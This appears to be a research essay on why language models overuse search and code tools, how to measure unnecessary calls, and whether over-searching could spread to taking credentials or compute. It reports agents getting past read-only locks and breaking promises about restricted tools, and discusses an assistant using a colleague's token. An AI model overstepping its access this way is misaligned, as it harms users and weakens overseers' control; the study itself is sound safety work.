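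In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) measured how much people would pay to learn the result of a lottery early. In each round, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they could watch five cards turn over that revealed whether they had won, or five cards that revealed nothing. The informative cards were free in some rounds and cost 1, 3 or 5 cents in others, deducted from any winnings. Participants knew that their choice couldn't affect the lottery.

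Someone who valued information only as a means would be indifferent when the cards were free and would never pay for them. The 40 participants in the first experiment chose the informative cards well over half the time when they were free. They chose them less often as the price rose, but still sometimes chose them at every price. A mathematical model that included a dislike of prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 people better than one based only on expected winnings, though Bennett and colleagues point out that a liking for information would predict the same choices.

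People will even accept pain to find something out. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) let 40 people choose whether to have a painful heat stimulus on the forearm in exchange for learning how much they had won on a coin flip. The winnings went into their total either way. Participants accepted less often as the pain increased, but still accepted the highest level nearly half the time.

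Bennett and colleagues suggest that a general liking for information could be useful in ordinary life, where it is often too hard to calculate how useful a piece of information will be. It would encourage exploration that sometimes turns out to help. Training might give a language model a similar tendency for the same reason, but these experiments show it only in people.

Some searching that looks like a goal may happen only because the model hasn't worked out that every likely result would leave its answer the same. Tversky and Shafir found a similar error in people, who often put off deciding whether to buy a holiday in Hawaii until they knew an exam result, even when they would buy it whether they passed or failed. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) suggests that people are reluctant to think through what they would do in each case, and reports that the inconsistency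 disappears when they are made aware of their preferences. If a model searches for the same reason, asking it beforehand what it would answer after each result should reduce its searching, while a model that wanted the information for its own sake would have no reason to stop.

### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what should happen if the model's training included no price and the experimenter then changes its situation without retraining it.

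| Explanation | Calls get a stated price | The question is easy | The question is unanswerable | The answer is already in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Drops the least useful calls first | Calls only if real doubt remains | Stops once further searching looks hopeless, if declining is an acceptable answer | Stops, except to check a doubtful source |
| Missing cost | May change little until the price enters the training reward | Calls if this helped even slightly in training | May search to the limit if training never rewarded declining | May still call, since training never penalized it |
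| Misjudged knowledge | Drops some calls but keeps others that gain too little | Calls when it doubts an answer it knows | Searches too long if it overrates the tool | Stops, because it no longer relies on memory |
| Habit | Changes little at first | Calls about as often as on hard questions | Continues while the tool is available | Still calls |
| Information wanted for itself | Calls less, but still pays for some useless information | May look up details that can't affect the answer | Continues while results bring something new | May look up related facts |

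A model that makes fewer calls when they have a price isn't necessarily weighing how useful they are. People in the lottery and pain experiments bought less information as it became more expensive, even though none of it could raise their winnings. To show that a model is weighing usefulness, we would need to see it give up the useless calls and keep the useful ones.

Searching on unanswerable questions is also hard to interpret. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, and searching carries no penalty, even a careful reasoner may search until it reaches the limit. Giving the model the answer in advance distinguishes the explanations better. A model that searches instrumentally and one that merely doubts its memory should both stop, while one that searches out of habit should continue. To tell the first two apart, we can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on easy questions.

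### When a useful search becomes a habit

The explanations can also be true together. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* attributes overuse to a missing penalty for tool calls combined with models misjudging what they already know. Without a penalty, even a tiny expected gain justifies a call, and a model that misjudges its knowledge expects a gain where there is none. Fixing only one of these problems would still leave some unnecessary calls.

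Reinforcement learning can also turn a useful means into a habit. Early in training, a model that searches gets more hard questions right, so the algorithm makes searching more likely. Because the same parameters control what the model does on easy questions, it may start to search on those too. If every attempt at an easy question succeeds, as with the capital of France, the reward does nothing to reverse this. The usefulness of searching would then explain how the behavior arose, but not why it continues.

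The cause may differ between searches on the same question. A model could make its first search out of habit, then choose to search again because the first result lacked information it needed. Counting only the total number of searches would not reveal this difference, so researchers need to test the first search separately from later ones.

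## The case that information seeking leads to other resources, and the reply

There are three main arguments that a model that over-searches might come to take passwords or computing power that nobody gave it. First, some information requires a login or a payment, so an agent that wants it has a reason to want access. Second, training may teach a model to get past anything that blocks an answer, not just failed searches. Third, an agent that reasons about what is useful may notice that access and computing power are useful for the same reason information is. Each argument has a reply, and an ordinary office task helps show where the two sides disagree.

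### A locked file

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary of last quarter's travel spending. The assistant's account can read a preliminary version of the figures but can't open the spreadsheet that contains the final ones. While looking for the spreadsheet, the assistant finds a colleague's access token, which works like a password, in a settings file. The token would open the spreadsheet, but nobody has said whether the assistant may use it.

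When a cautious system reaches a locked resource, it asks the manager for access, or it writes the summary from the preliminary figures and says so. *AC4A* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can open, includes a mode for each response. In one, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In the other, it suggests a way to avoid the locked resource or asks how to proceed. According to the paper, these modes are most secure when the user creates the permissions by hand. A third mode lets the system work out which permissions it lacks and grant them itself, which the paper describes as suitable only for experiments or cases where a later audit is enough.

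An instrumental system compares its options by how much each would improve the summary, and uses the token if that option comes out ahead.

A habitual system repeats what earned rewards in similar situations. If its training involved only a search engine, it rephrases its query and searches again, perhaps until it runs out of actions. It leaves the token alone only because it never learned to use one.

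### Access as a means to information

The simplest argument that information seeking leads to seeking other resources is that access is valuable for the information it provides. Suppose the preliminary figures give a correct summary 60% of the time and the final figures always do. Suppose also that the manager grants access in time in 80% of cases, and that the assistant otherwise uses the preliminary figures. Asking for access then produces a correct summary 92% of the time (80% plus 60% of the remaining 20%), while using the token always produces one.

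An agent that cared only about the summary would use the token, but it would gain only 0.08 over the best permitted option, which is the right comparison. Even a mild aversion to using other people's credentials could outweigh a gain that small. If nobody were available to grant access, the gain would rise to 0.40. If the manager had pasted the final figures into the request, the gain would fall to zero and an instrumental system would leave the spreadsheet alone. So this argument applies to useful searches, and over-searching adds to it only if the model also wants files it doesn't need.

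The obvious reply is that the user offers the search tool and permits its use, but doesn't offer the token or permit its use. An agent can strongly want information and still refuse to use the token to get it, just as Thorstad wants money but wouldn't rob a bank.

This reply assumes that the agent's learned constraints cover the case. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn that a system pursuing one goal strongly may exploit even small gaps in the constraints it has learned. They imagine a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, it will probably find some ways of making money that it considers honest and we don't. Similarly, an assistant that has learned not to steal passwords might not count it as stealing to use a token from a file it was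 allowed to read.

It also assumes that the agent recognizes a refusal. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one, simulating both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. All three agents tested got past the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. In many of these runs, the agent probably treated the error as a fault to repair. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the flag that protected the file, cleared it and continued without checking with the user.

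When the researchers added a written rule against editing or unlocking read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still did it in 13 runs. This lock prevented writing rather than reading, so the agents were trying to finish a job, not find information. Still, the result supports the reply where the rule is explicit, at least for two of the three models. It is much less reassuring where the only sign of a limit is an error message, as with the spreadsheet.

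### A lesson about obstacles

Training like that of *Search-R1* reinforces trying another query when the first returns nothing useful. The model might learn a narrow lesson, to rephrase a query that fails, or a broad one, to find a way around any obstacle between it and the answer. If the only obstacles in training are bad search results, both lessons earn the same reward.

Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar ambiguity. Langosco and others trained agents to open boxes, each of which used up one key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting more keys always helped. When the experimenters made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. Ngo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen on a larger scale, because many real tasks require resources and training on them may reinforce acquiring resources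 as a goal.

A system that had learned the broad lesson would treat the locked spreadsheet like a failed query and use the token, perhaps even if the preliminary figures were good enough. It could do this without working out how useful the file was, so a habit can be harmful. When an edit failed in one of the runs with the written rule, Kimi K3 immediately ran a command to unlock the file, then reread the rule and put its change in a different file. Lim and Neo describe the unlock command as reflexive.

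But training also rewards models for staying within instructions, and that behavior can generalize too. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A model's persistence in searching for information may carry over to getting past locks, but its obedience may carry over as well, and the argument about obstacles gives no reason to think that persistence will be stronger.

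There is also some evidence that behavior spreads less when the training context makes it legitimate. Betley and others found that models trained to write insecure code became hostile or toxic on unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this didn't happen when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asked for the bad trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. The researchers think the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

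By analogy, if a model's instructions allow unlimited searches, there is already an innocent explanation for its frequent searching. The model could learn to search heavily without learning anything about breaking rules. This is probably the best reason to expect that over-searching won't spread to other behavior.

The analogy has limits, though, because harmless training data can also have effects that spread. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too gave some misaligned answers elsewhere.

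Habits also don't always stay confined to the setting in which they were trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. As these metaphors became more common under that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what determines how far a trained behavior spreads. They trained 120 models, each on one of four behaviors under one of 15 system prompts. A behavior tended to spread further when the prompt put the model in a state close to its default (the correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other). This suggests that over-searching learned under a plain prompt could appear under many others.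 But they measured only the trained behavior or a close relative of it, and using a token is a different kind of act from searching.

### The same reason applied to compute

Tarsney holds that resources, like information, give an agent power. An agent that searches because it has reasoned that knowing more will help could also reason that a faster processor or wider permissions would help. It could apply the same reasoning to credentials the first time it had the chance to take them, without any training on them.

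This argument predicts little about the travel summary. Extra compute would barely improve a one-page document, and the assistant needs the spreadsheet only once. An instrumental system that cared only about this summary might use the token but would have no reason to keep it. Ngo and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that fetches coffee, for which survival is useful only until the coffee arrives. They worry more about goals that cover long periods and many tasks. An assistant that wanted to do well on every future request would have a reason to keep the token and give itself permanent access to the finance folder.

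A model that searches out of habit whenever it has a search tool hasn't concluded that information is useful, so it has no conclusion to extend to other resources such as compute. This reply is correct about the habit itself, but the same model might still plan carefully about permissions. Showing that over-searching is habitual would remove it as evidence of a wider tendency, but wouldn't show that the model lacks one.

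Even in an agent that does reason this way, the resulting tendency may be weak. Gallow makes this point, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts it, although its own argument relies on instrumental convergence. Training on correct answers also doesn't necessarily strengthen such reasoning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) found that it became more common in one model's responses early in reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting level, though they tested only what the model wrote, not what it did.

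### What would count as evidence

The arguments predict different things about the locked file, so an experimenter can test them separately by changing the task.

| Argument | Evidence for spread | Evidence for narrowness |
|---|---|---|
| Access is a means to information | Uses the token more often when the spreadsheet matters more or nobody can grant access | Asks or reports the gap however much the spreadsheet matters |
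| Training teaches a lesson about obstacles | Extra search training makes the model use the token more often, even when the preliminary figures would do | Extra search training increases searching but not use of the token |
| Compute and access are useful for the same reason | Takes access or compute that only later tasks could use | Takes nothing beyond what this task needs |

*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark of this behavior, varies several of these conditions, including permissions and whether the honest way to finish the task is blocked.

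Using the token once would be weak evidence that a system is acting instrumentally to get a valuable spreadsheet, since a system with a habit of clearing errors might use the token just because the spreadsheet is locked. Pasting the final figures into the request would distinguish the two, just as supplying the answer in advance does for searches.

### Transfer or a common cause

If a survey of many models found that those that searched most were also the most likely to use the token, information seeking might have led them to seek other resources. But the same result could appear if some models tend to ignore limits. Such a model would ignore both a request to search no more than three times and a lock, without either behavior having led to the other.

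Transfer, in the strict sense, means that a tendency learned in one kind of task appears in another kind that the model wasn't trained on. Here it would mean that learning to search changed what the model does with tokens. If the two behaviors instead have a common cause, reducing the searching alone would not change how the model uses tokens.

One possible common cause is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the system that scores its answers) rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measured how far the copies' behavior diverged. In a training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions tended to act more in line with what the grader supposedly rewarded. In one test, a late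 version's willingness to break a promise not to use a restricted tool depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Such a model might both search without limit and use the token because it expects only the finished answer to count.

Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can cheat by following a narrow learned rule, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. A common cause therefore needs separate evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests what such evidence might look like inside a model. One internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks than in its baseline, although neither model gave any misaligned answers on the paper's main test.

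The results from Lim and Neo count slightly against a single cause. If weak attention to limits explained everything, the same model should have been the worst in every scenario. Instead, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got past the read-only lock, and Kimi K3 most often made changes when the user had only asked a question. But there were only three models, and the margin was small in two of the three scenarios. Credential use was also rare, at 1 to 6 runs in 100, partly because some runs never gave the agent a realistic chance to find any credentials.

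Having more opportunities could also produce a link, without transfer or a common cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives a model more chances to take unwanted actions. If a model gets past 1% of the locks it meets, it has a 1% chance of getting past the lock on a task with one, but about an 18% chance of getting past at least one on a task with twenty. A model that searches more meets more locks, so it would get past more of them even if it treated each one the same way as a model that searches less.

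A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenter would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one in a way that increases its searching and one in a way that doesn't. Neither copy's training would mention limits. Both copies would then face the same number of locked files. If the copy that searches more also used the token more often, that would be good evidence of transfer. If the two behaved alike, the link in the survey would more likely come from a common cause or from opportunity.

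Even then, a tendency might be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that passed the standard tests after further training on benign data, but occasionally misbehaved when prompts resembled the original harmful data. The experimenter should therefore include some locked files that the model encounters mid-search, presented in the format used in its training.

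## How to judge whether a tool call was necessary

A transcript doesn't show what a model would have done without a tool. When a model searches for the capital of France and answers "Paris", we call the search unnecessary because we are confident it would have said "Paris" anyway. For most questions we can't be so confident, and we have to run the model again without the tool to find out. Overall measures such as tokens per correct answer can show that a model is wasteful, but they don't identify which calls were unnecessary.

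### Running each question three ways

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on each question under three conditions. The model either had no tool, had to use the tool with a query it wrote itself, or could choose whether to use it. The tools were a web search engine and a calculator, each tested with three sets of questions.

A model needs the tool on a question if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. The tool's utility on that question is

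utility = score with the tool forced − score with no tool

Utility is negative when the tool makes the answer worse. It can't exceed the room for improvement, so a model that scores 0.9 out of 1 without the tool can gain at most 0.1. But needing help doesn't guarantee positive utility, because the search may find nothing or the model may misread what it finds.

Affordability is whether a call's gain justifies the resources it uses. A model with a budget of K calls does best by using them on the K questions with the largest positive gains.

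With no price or budget, the best possible policy calls the tool exactly when its utility is positive, and so gets the better of the two scores on every question. Wu and colleagues call this an upper bound because it requires seeing both outcomes. The table gives some of their results, with brackets showing the share of questions on which the model chose to call the tool.

| Model and task | No tool | Tool forced | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
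|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, describing entities | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5, squaring long numbers | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, describing entities | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, describing entities | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, word problems with large numbers | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 (97%) | 0.19 |

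In the entity task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share it judged correct. On average, search barely improved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whether the model had to search or chose to. The hindsight optimum is still nine points above the score it reached with its own choices. Wu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 both makes unnecessary calls and misses useful ones, though some of those nine points may be due to luck.

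Search helped GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, much more. Wu and colleagues sorted its scores into low, middle and high bands. With search, 44% of the 350 entities that had scored in the low and middle bands without it moved to a higher band, while 32% of the 150 in the high band moved down. One entity that moved down was "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the color and made no false claims. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the model wrote about football clubs instead. Its score fell from 1 to 0.58.

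The researchers also asked the models whether they needed help, without describing a particular tool. The answers varied with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after saying it needed no help. When the prompt stated a price per search and how many searches remained, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still tended to go over budget. None controlled their searching when they had to work out for themselves how many searches remained.

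Wu and colleagues report that the models also used limited budgets on the wrong questions. They compared the models with an optimum that picks the best K questions from the whole set, which is a strict standard because a model sees only one question at a time.

### Predicting which calls will help

The hindsight optimum is a fair target only if a model can tell in advance which calls will help. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict need and utility from the internal activations of the six open models, much as *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* did for need. For most of the models, the need classifier was more accurate than the model's own statements about need. Utility was harder to predict. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

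The need classifier can replace the model in deciding when to call the tool. On the word problems, this cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's tool calls from 63% of questions to 34%, while its score went from 0.61 to 0.62. But forced search hurt GPT-OSS-120B on questions from real ChatGPT users, so letting the classifier send it to search whenever it needed help lowered its score from 0.57 to 0.50.

In the main results for the entity task, always searching scored 5 to 13 points below the hindsight optimum for the six open models. No need classifier beat always searching, although they came close or matched it with fewer calls. (A table in the appendix gives two of the models higher scores.) So either the helpful searches are hard to identify in advance, or many of them only looked helpful by chance.

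### Judging one call at a time

In this setup the model makes at most one call before answering, so the comparison can't detect redundant calls such as the third search about Britney Spears. Tang and colleagues measure these with a redundant-search share, the number of searches a model makes after it has enough evidence, divided by all its searches. The share is one in three in the Britney Spears example, and it rose towards 50% in their training run.

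The hard part is deciding when the evidence became sufficient. Tang and colleagues run four attempts with search allowed and base their training penalty on the fewest searches in any correct attempt. If one attempt guesses correctly after a single search, a necessary second search will look redundant.

When they evaluate finished models, they instead count a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the documents it retrieves. A search for the capital of France would be redundant even as the model's first step, while a late search that found a new but irrelevant fact, such as which county McComb is in, might not be. On average, 13% to 16% of searches were redundant for the models they trained with an outcome-only reward. This is compatible with the 50% figure because the two measures count different searches.

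Another approach is to have a judge read the transcript and label each call as necessary or unnecessary. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which covers questions about images, uses 100 blinded cases labelled for whether the tool was necessary. *CARE-PO* (2026) has a judge label every call, and reports that the judge considered 21% of the calls its training removed to be necessary. Either the training removed some useful calls or the judge counted too many calls as necessary. Labels alone can't show which, because a judge has to guess what the model would have done without the call.

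A more direct test is to remove one call and its result from the transcript, let the model continue from that point several times, and compare its success rate with the rate when the result is kept. *AdaVDR* (2026) applies a similar standard to a system that researches questions about videos. It counts a call as necessary if the call retrieves useful information that the model can't recover if the call is skipped. Only 54.6% of calls met this standard on one benchmark, and training that took necessity into account raised the figure to 76.2%.

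When an experimenter removes a search from a recorded run, the model has to generate the rest of the run again, because its later steps depend on what it has read. The original steps may include queries that the model might never have written without that search. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), which estimates the effect of removing parts of an agent by replaying recorded runs, warns that one unchecked error may cause later actions to diverge from the recording. The experimenter also needs several continuations, since one success or failure could be luck.

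If removing a tool call doesn't lower accuracy, the model may still have needed the information and gotten it another way. *Draw2Think* (2026) studies a model that solves geometry problems with software for drawing and measuring figures. When the researchers took away the measuring tools, the model's calls to an algebra solver across 379 problems rose from 13 to 226. The experimenter should therefore run the test both with and without other calls allowed.

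Removing calls one at a time also fails when two searches return the same fact. Removing either search leaves the fact in the transcript, so both look unnecessary even if the model needed one of them. The experimenter can avoid this by stopping the run after each search and making the model answer. Any searches made after the success rate reaches its final level are redundant. Zhang and colleagues forced answers in a similar way when they tested models with a failing search tool.

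### Hindsight and foresight

A tool call can be worth making even if it turns out to be useless. In the earlier example, a search changed the model's answer only one time in twenty. If the penalty for searching is small enough, the model should still make all twenty searches, because it can't know beforehand which one will matter. Judging each search by its result would make nineteen of them look unnecessary.

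To judge whether a call was reasonable when the model made it, we need to compare the average gain over many runs of the same question, or similar ones, with the resources the call uses. We also have to choose between the true gain and the model's own estimate of it, since a model that underestimates what it can recall overestimates the gain from a search.

An unnecessary call is not always irrational. A high count of unnecessary calls shows that a model overuses tools, but not whether it is pursuing information as a means to an end, acting out of habit or misjudging what it knows.

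### Confirming, citing and updating

A search that only confirms an answer is the most common example of a reasonable call with no visible effect. It is useful because it might catch a mistake, and we can measure that benefit only by averaging over many questions. Confirmation might also help a model say how sure it is, which a score for correctness alone doesn't measure.

A model that already knows a claim may still need to search if the user asks for a reference. The entity task gives no credit for references, so finding one would have zero utility there unless the search also changed the share of correct claims. Wu and colleagues accept that need and utility depend on what is scored. They also scored GPT-OSS-120B on completeness and relevance. Search lowered completeness in 11.4% of the answers that already had full marks for completeness, and relevance in 8.5% of those that had full marks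 for relevance.

Other searches check whether a fact is out of date. One of the short factual questions asks who the richest billionaire in China is. A model that remembers the right name from its training text can't know whether the ranking has changed since, so it is sensible to check even if the answer turns out to be the same. If the ranking has changed but the answer key hasn't, a test will unfairly mark the model wrong for finding the current name. Checking is useless in *Search-R1*, though, because its copy of Wikipedia dates from 2018, but the model would have to know that date to realize it.

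### How chance makes a useless tool look useful

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly with or without a tool, so the tool doesn't improve its accuracy, and suppose its runs are independent. If we run 100 questions once with the tool and once without, we should expect roughly these results.

| | Right with the tool | Wrong with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 64 | 16 |
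| Wrong without the tool | 16 | 4 |

Chance alone makes the tool seem to have helped on 16 questions and harmed the model on another 16. Taking the better result on each question gives a hindsight optimum of 96%, sixteen points above what the model can really achieve. Chance also makes the tool seem to work best where the model needs it, since it "fixes" 16 of the 20 questions the model got wrong alone, and seem risky where the model doesn't, since it "spoils" 16 of the other 80. This effect is called regression to the mean. Questions picked for an unusually bad result tend to do better the next time, whatever we change.

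The size of the illusion depends on how the model's mistakes are spread across questions. If the model always got the same 80 questions right and the same 20 wrong, the optimum would be 80% and there would be no illusion. A question the model gets right with probability p adds p × (1 − p) to the apparent gain. This amount is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

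The remedy is to sort the questions with one set of runs and score them with another. In the example, we would mark the 16 questions where the tool seemed to help, then run all the questions again, with the tool on those 16 and without it on the rest. The model would score about 80%, and the 16-point gain would disappear.

*CARE-PO* takes this precaution when it studies how training changed the number of calls on each question. It uses one run of the base model to identify which questions took many calls, and a separate run to compare with the trained model. The base model's call counts vary between runs. If one question took ten more calls than another in the first run, it took only about nine more in the second.

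### Which published figures are exposed

This problem can affect the hindsight optimum in Wu and colleagues' comparison, because it picks the better of two scores and then reports that same score. It can also affect the shares of questions that search helped or harmed. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at a setting that leaves some randomness in its choice of words, and the open models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Temperature 0 makes a run repeatable but doesn't remove the problem, because the prompts with and without the tool differ, and a small difference in wording can change the score on a borderline question in either direction.

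Still, the illusion must be smaller in some of the paper's results than in the example. On the word problems, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 with no tool and 0.75 with the calculator forced. If every question had been equally hard and the runs independent, the optimum would have been about 0.93. The actual optimum was 0.76, so the model mostly got the same questions right both times.

The average scores aren't biased by selection, since nobody picked the questions by their results. The difference between the number of questions helped and the number harmed isn't biased either, because chance alone should produce about as many of each. The calculator did real harm to Llama-3.2-3B on the word problems, turning 219 right answers wrong and only 10 wrong answers right. Forced search helped GPT-5.5 on about 11% of the short factual questions and harmed it on about 19%. Much of the help could be luck, but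 the net loss of eight points is probably real.

The grade-school math results in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* have the same weakness. The paper ran each problem eight times without tools, classed it as simple if at least half the runs succeeded and complex otherwise, and used those same eight runs as the baseline. If the model solves a problem half the time, its eight runs would average 61% correct when the problem is classed as simple and 31% when it is classed as complex. New runs with a tool that had no effect would average 50% in both cases, so the tool would seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on simple problems and raise it by 19 on complex ones.

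Most of the simple problems were much easier than that, with average baselines above 90%, so the distortion there is probably small. It could account for a drop of 1.6 points, like those for two of the Qwen models, but not for Llama-3.2-3B's drop from 88.6% to 39.4%.

The paper's later experiment comes close to the remedy. It sorted problems by their success rate over 1,024 runs without tools, enough that luck barely affected the sorting, and measured accuracy with tools in eight separate runs. Tools still often lowered accuracy on problems the model already solved reliably. For Qwen3-8B, this began at a success rate of around 80% without tools. The harm on easy problems therefore seems real, at least for a code interpreter.

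Tang and colleagues face a milder version of the problem. They label a question as needing no search if the model answers it correctly in at least two of four attempts without search. A question the model gets right 30% of the time would pass this test about 35% of the time, so some of the searches they penalize in training are probably needed. But mislabelling can't explain why their outcome-only models searched on every question they could answer without it, because a model that always searches will score 100% on that measure whatever the labels.

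### A procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a model overuses a tool could proceed as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a good answer, including whether it needs a source or must be current, and set a price for each call.
2. Run every question several times with no tool, several times with the tool forced and several times with a free choice. Keep the rest of the prompt as similar as possible.
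3. Use half of the no-tool runs to pick out the questions the model answers reliably on its own. Set those runs aside.
4. On those questions, count how often the model calls the tool when it is free to choose. These are the unnecessary calls.
5. Use the remaining no-tool runs and the forced runs to measure how much the tool improves the score on those questions. If the average gain is larger than the price, the calls were reasonable even though they were unnecessary.
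6. Where the model makes several calls, stop it after each one and have it answer several times. Count the calls it makes after its success rate has reached its final level. These are the redundant calls.
7. As a check, compare two sets of no-tool runs as if one of them had used the tool. Any questions that seem helped or harmed show how much of the main result could be chance.

Small gains take many runs to detect. The experimenter needs about 220 runs of each kind for a rise from 90% to 95% to be twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). Few people will do that for a single question, so it usually makes sense to pool similar questions and judge the model's calls across the whole group.

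## How often models make calls they do not need

Published rates of unneeded tool calls range from zero to 98%, and the same model can make many unneeded calls in one test and few in another. The highest rates come mostly from older open models and models trained specifically to solve problems with tools. Many recent models almost never call a tool on an easy question if the prompt explains when to call one. On some research tasks, searching too little is a bigger problem than searching too much.

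### Grade-school math with a tool at hand

In February 2025, *SMART* tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Each model answered every question by reasoning alone, and then again with tools that it could use or ignore. The paper defines

overuse rate = α × β

where α is the share of all questions the model gets right without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls at least one tool when it can. The rate was 66.2% for Llama and 30.3% for Mistral.

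A model that is worse at math can have a lower overuse rate, because the formula includes α, the share of questions the model gets right without tools. That share was 82.3% for Llama and 50.6% for Mistral. Dividing the overuse rates by these figures gives β, the share of those questions on which the model still called a tool, as about 80% for Llama and 60% for Mistral. On MATH, a harder set, the same rough calculation gives a β of about 67% for Llama and 72% for Mistral, even though their published overuse rates were 35.6% and 12.5%. The count also seems to rest on one attempt per question, so it includes some lucky guesses as knowledge.

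*SMART* also tested two agent systems built on OpenAI's GPT models, XAgent and AgentGPT. The researchers gave them 50 GSM8K questions that need no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. AgentGPT ran code 16 times. XAgent made 44 tool calls, 35 of them to its file system. The systems took about ten times as long as GPT alone. At least some of XAgent's file calls saved results unnecessarily, which wasted time but gathered no information.

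*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* ran a larger version of this test in April 2026, with 16 models and a Python interpreter. It counted a GSM8K question as easy for a model if the model got it right in at least four of eight attempts without the tool. On easy questions, the models averaged 0.93 calls per question. That figure is the average of three group averages, and weighting every model equally gives 0.87. The models differ so much that neither average means much.

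| Model | Calls per easy question | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3% | 94.2% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 1.20 | 89.9% | 96.9% |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 98.1% | 91.8% |

ReTool-32B and SimpleTIR-7B belong to a group of four models that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with code. The group averaged 1.42 calls per easy question, compared with 0.86 for ordinary open models, and the paper treats this gap as a sign that such training makes overuse worse. But ReTool-32B accounts for nearly all of the gap, since the other three models averaged 0.87.

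The models called the tool about as often on easy questions, where they didn't need it, as on hard ones. The commercial models averaged 0.53 calls per easy question and 0.58 per hard one, and the differences in the other two groups of models were about as small.

Some of the paper's numbers look wrong. Only 360 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions counted as easy for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper's figures imply that Haiku got about 36% of GSM8K right without tools, while Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller and older model, got about 77%. GPT-5.2 solved 50 problems from a high-school math competition with 99.8% accuracy by reasoning alone, but with only 52.3% accuracy when it had the interpreter. In both cases, a fault in the test setup, such as a program that misread the answers, seems more likely than a real difference in ability.

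GPT-5.2's smaller loss on GSM8K is also puzzling, because the model rarely called the tool. It averaged 0.10 calls per easy question, so at most one attempt in ten included a call. If the calls caused the whole 4.3-point loss, at least 43% of the attempts with a call must have gone from right to wrong, on problems the model nearly always solves. The same calculation gives 55% for GLM-4.6. It seems more likely that having the tool changed the models' answers even when they didn't call it.

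### When an unused tool changes the answer

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, with one tool for each subject. The weather tool, for example, looks up current conditions. One question in each pair needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other doesn't ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). The tool can't answer the second kind of question, so calling it for one is useless as well as unnecessary.

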